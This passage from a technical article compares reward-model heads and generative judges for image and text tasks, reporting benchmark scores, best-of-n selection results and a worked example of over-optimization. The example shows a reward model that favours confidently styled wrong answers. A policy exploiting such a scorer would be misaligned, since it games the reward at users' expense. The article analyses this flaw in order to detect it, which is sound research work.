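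4. Train a weight vector with the Bradley–Terry loss to score originals above altered copies. In each batch of eight pairs, every original competes with every copy.

A head on the 2-billion-parameter model has 2,048 weights, and one CPU core can produce 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds. The method still uses some human work, since people wrote the captions and the team used a labeled benchmark to pick the layer.

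Pairing a caption with a copy that has a detail changed keeps the author and style the same, and usually the length. A head trained instead on human captions paired with captions written by the policy learned to distinguish human writing from model writing. It ranked only 36 percent of pairs correctly on Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark of responses about images, where guessing gets 50 percent.

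The choice of layer mattered more than in most of the text experiments. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a head six layers below the top scored 63.3 on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, 5.8 points more than a head on the last layer. But the team had used this benchmark to choose the layer, which inflates the result. On VL-RewardBench, which the team had not used to choose the layer, the gap was 2.1 points. The largest model's head scored 72.4 there, 6.6 points above the published score of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

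### Same benchmark score, different reward

Li and colleagues next trained two heads with the same recipe on different altered captions. They used a separate model, CLIP, to measure how well each caption matched its image, and sorted the pairs by how much the alteration lowered the match. One head learned from the quarter of pairs with the largest drops and the other from the quarter with the smallest. (The paper's abstract calls these halves.)

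The two heads scored almost the same on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, 59.7 and 60.3. On the part of VL-RewardBench about hallucination, where a response describes something that isn't in the image, they scored 72.0 and 78.4. With 749 pairs, that 6.4-point gap is unlikely to be chance. On the reasoning part, the first head scored higher, 63.4 to 56.8.

CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43 percent of pairs the change came after that point. The quarter of pairs with the smallest drops in CLIP score came from this group, so the two heads differ partly in whether they were trained on changes near the beginning or the end of long captions.

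The mathematics makes it clear how two heads can tie and still differ. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², the best weights satisfy

w = (1/λ) · average of σ(−w · d) · d,

where d is the difference between the hidden states in a training pair. The weight vector is a sum of these differences, in which pairs that the head still gets wrong count most. Different pairs therefore give a different vector. (The team's optimizer doesn't solve exactly this problem, so the formula is a guide to its heads rather than a description of them.) A benchmark checks only whether w · d is positive on its own pairs, and two quite different vectors can agree on most of those.

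### Choosing among 16 responses

The team then used the heads for best-of-16 selection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 500 hard questions about photos, for policies with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| How the answer was chosen | Smaller policy | Larger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step, no selection | 68.4 | 64.8 |
| Most common of the 16 answers | 73.6 | 66.8 |
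| Log-probability under the untrained 2-billion model | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| Head on the 2-billion model | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| Head on the 8-billion model | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| A correct answer whenever there is one | 94.0 | 88.4 |

The larger head was more accurate than the smaller one on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench (65.8 against 60.2) but worse at choosing among the larger policy's answers. That selection gap is weak evidence, since it was only 3.6 points on 500 questions. The mismatch is clearer in the third row, where the untrained model's log-probabilities ranked only 57 percent of VL-RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with about 68 percent for the heads, but selected among the larger policy's answers about as well as the heads did.

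Results were worse for captions, measured by the share that mention an object missing from the photo. That share averaged 37.1 percent without selection and rose to 39.7 percent when the 8-billion-parameter head chose among 16 captions. A perfect selector would have reached 7.7 percent. Yet when the team added copies of captions with a single error inserted to the candidates, every scorer ranked the original above its damaged copy at least 93 percent of the time. The heads had learned to detect altered sentences, but this didn't help them find the most truthful of 16 unaltered captions.

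To match the training pairs to the task, Li and colleagues then retrained the 2-billion-parameter head on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own responses, which automatic checks had sorted into right and wrong. The share of captions with a missing object fell to 32.1 percent, 5.1 points below no selection (95 percent interval 3.1 to 7.1). It fell by 4.1 points on caption prompts that the head hadn't trained on. The retrained head was the best at selecting captions but had the lowest score on VL-RewardBench, where it dropped from 67.9 to 61.5.

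The improvement covers only about a sixth of the distance to a perfect selector, and the same check supplied both the training labels and the final measure. That check counts mentioned objects that aren't in the image, so it would not detect a caption that had become vaguer. Benchmark accuracy does not always drop. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a head that started from the altered-caption weights and was then trained on checked responses scored 69.0 on VL-RewardBench, one point higher than before that further training. Even for the smaller head, the reasoning score on a third benchmark rose slightly, although the abstract describes a fall on every benchmark.

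### How a more accurate reward model can select worse

Benchmark accuracy averages over responses from many models and counts every misranked pair equally. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring response from a single policy, so a ranking error affects the result only if it changes which response scores highest.

Suppose half of a policy's responses are good. Reward model A scores good responses 1 and bad ones 0, except that it gives a 2 to the one in 25 bad responses that have a confident style. Reward model B gives a 1 to 60 percent of the good responses and a 0 to everything else, and picks at random when scores tie.

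| Test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking a good response above a bad one | 96% | 80% |
| Finding the one good response among four | 88% | 70% |
| Best-of-4 returns a good response | 87% | 83% |
| Best-of-16 returns a good response | 72% | 99.8% |
| Best-of-64 returns a good response | 27% | over 99.9% |

Reward model A scores much higher than B on both benchmark tests, including the one in the style of RewardBench 2. But 28 percent of batches of 16 contain at least one confident bad response, and A always picks one when they do. With batches of 64, selecting by A's scores gives worse results than no selection. B misses many good responses, but this hardly matters because selection requires it to recognize only one per batch.

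This is another case of over-optimization, and A's benchmark accuracy doesn't reveal it because A's errors are rare. A would score 100 percent if the benchmark's responses came from models that never write in the confident style.

### Does this carry over to text?

Text reward models can fail in the same way. Seven general-purpose reward models did worse than random selection on Yuan and colleagues' test of culturally appropriate behavior. In Gui and colleagues' experiments, the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron made code worse.

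But the correlation of 0.87 across 113 text reward models is much stronger evidence about text than a comparison of a few heads on image tasks. Li and colleagues' first heads also learned from a very narrow kind of mistake. Ordinary preference data contains whole responses with many kinds of flaws, which are closer to the responses a selector chooses among. The gap is therefore probably smaller for text in most cases. However, Malik and colleagues fine-tuned the backbones of their own reward models. A head on a frozen text backbone may be closer to Li's case, since its training pairs determine everything it learns.

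For text, a benchmark is useful for ruling out poor reward models. To choose among the good ones, a developer can follow Li and colleagues' recommendation and test how well each picks from responses generated by the developer's own policy. This requires a batch of responses per prompt with reliable quality labels. Nakano and colleagues' formula then gives the result for every n up to the batch size.

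### Scalar heads and judges that write a verdict

A developer can use a generative judge, a language model that writes its verdict as text, instead of a reward model with a scalar head. Some judges compare two responses and name the better one, and others rate each response separately. Most now write out their reasoning first, so they can check a calculation or an instruction step by step, whereas a scalar head computes its score in one pass through the backbone.

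Writing out reasons before choosing a winner didn't improve accuracy in a test with matched data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected 6,766 training pairs with people's written reasons for their choices, then trained a linear head and text-generating judges from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama. The linear head ranked 91.5 percent of pairs correctly on the original RewardBench, and 94.1 percent with refinements such as weighting the loss by the strength of each preference. A judge that learned to write reasons before naming the winner got 88.1 percent, and one that only named the winner got 90.0 percent. However, these judges learned by imitating human explanations, and their training didn't reward reasoning that led to the right verdict.

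Reinforcement learning can supply that reward, but the results depend heavily on the details. In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2026) first used the common method, which gives a judge a reward of 1 for agreeing with the human label and 0 otherwise. The resulting judges did substantially worse than an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same pairs.

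Their own method keeps the reasoning and goes back to the Bradley–Terry idea. The judge writes several lines of reasoning about a response, and after each one the program reads off the probability of "Yes" to a question like "Is this response good?" If these probabilities average p₁ for one response and p₂ for the other, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is

p₁ / (p₁ + p₂).

Training then weights each pair by the predicted probability of the wrong answer, as the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss does. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly with a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

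| Scorer | Helpful and harmless | Following instructions | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Judge with the Bradley–Terry weight | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |
| Judge without the weight | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |

The judge's advantage is largest in math, where checking the steps should help most. The first test has 1,000 pairs, so a difference of 1.3 points on it could be due to chance.

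Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA found a similar division in *RLBFF* (2025). They trained scorers to answer yes or no to whether a response meets a stated principle, such as clarity. One version reasons before answering. The other answers immediately, and its score is log P(Yes) − log P(No). The softmax total cancels, so the score is the hidden state multiplied by the difference between the output layer's rows for "Yes" and "No". This is a linear scalar head, although the backbone here is fully trained rather than frozen. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test correctness, while PrincipleBench covers qualities such as clarity, relevance and lack of repetition.

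| Scorer | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Immediate yes or no | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Yes or no after reasoning | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

Reasoning raised the scores on the two correctness benchmarks but lowered them on six of the seven qualities in PrincipleBench, all except replying in the right language. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 84.0, so reasoning didn't help with every kind of correctness. The team suspects that models trained to reason about math and code concentrate on logical errors even when the question is about something like repetition. The comparison isn't exact, because the immediate version has 70 billion parameters and the reasoning version has 32 billion. The team also helped both versions by giving them a principle suited to each part of the benchmark. With one fixed principle, the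 immediate version's scores fell to 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench.

RewardBench 2 results from 2025 fit this pattern too. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with a scalar head had the highest overall score (84.1), ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge (79.5). Gemini was better at math (89.8 to 77.6) but worse at noticing off-topic responses (80.5 to 98.4). Newer general-purpose models may well do better as judges. On image tasks, Li and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter backbone was 4.7 points more accurate as a generative judge than with their linear head.

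#### Cost per candidate

Judges take far longer to run than scalar models. NVIDIA's immediate scorers took less than 0.1 seconds per task, while its reasoning judges took more than 10 seconds. If a task is one pair of responses, scoring 64 candidates one after another takes about 3 seconds with a scalar model and over 5 minutes with a judge. ProbeRM was about 20 times as fast as a written rubric.

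Judges that compare pairs have further difficulties in best-of-n. Finding a winner among 64 responses takes at least 63 comparisons, and the verdict can depend on the order in which the judge reads the responses. One 8-billion-parameter judge chose the better response in 77.1 percent of JudgeBench pairs when it came first and 65.1 percent when it came second. A scalar head scores each response alone, so order doesn't affect its scores. A judge can also rate responses one at a time, but Malik and colleagues found that judges often gave several of the four responses the same rating, and best-of-n can't use tied ratings to choose between responses.

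#### Use in training

Training a policy takes a huge number of scores, which favors scalar heads. Wang, Zeng and colleagues instead used their reasoning judge to provide the reward when training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. The policy's score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult chat prompts, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. They didn't repeat the training with the faster scorer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge was worth the extra computation. Malik and colleagues found that reward models with very different accuracy produced almost equally good policies, which gives some reason to doubt that it was.

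A scalar head is best suited to the first pass over many candidates, where speed matters most and many of the differences are in style, relevance or completeness, while a judge is best suited to a few close decisions about correctness. A developer can use the scalar head to produce a shortlist and the judge to choose from it. In the earlier example, if reward model A picked the top 4 of 16 responses and a judge always recognized a good one, the result would be good more than 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for A alone. Real judges make mistakes, including some of the same ones the scalar head makes. But the judge needs only three comparisons, all among the highest-scoring responses, where the scalar head's errors do the most damage.
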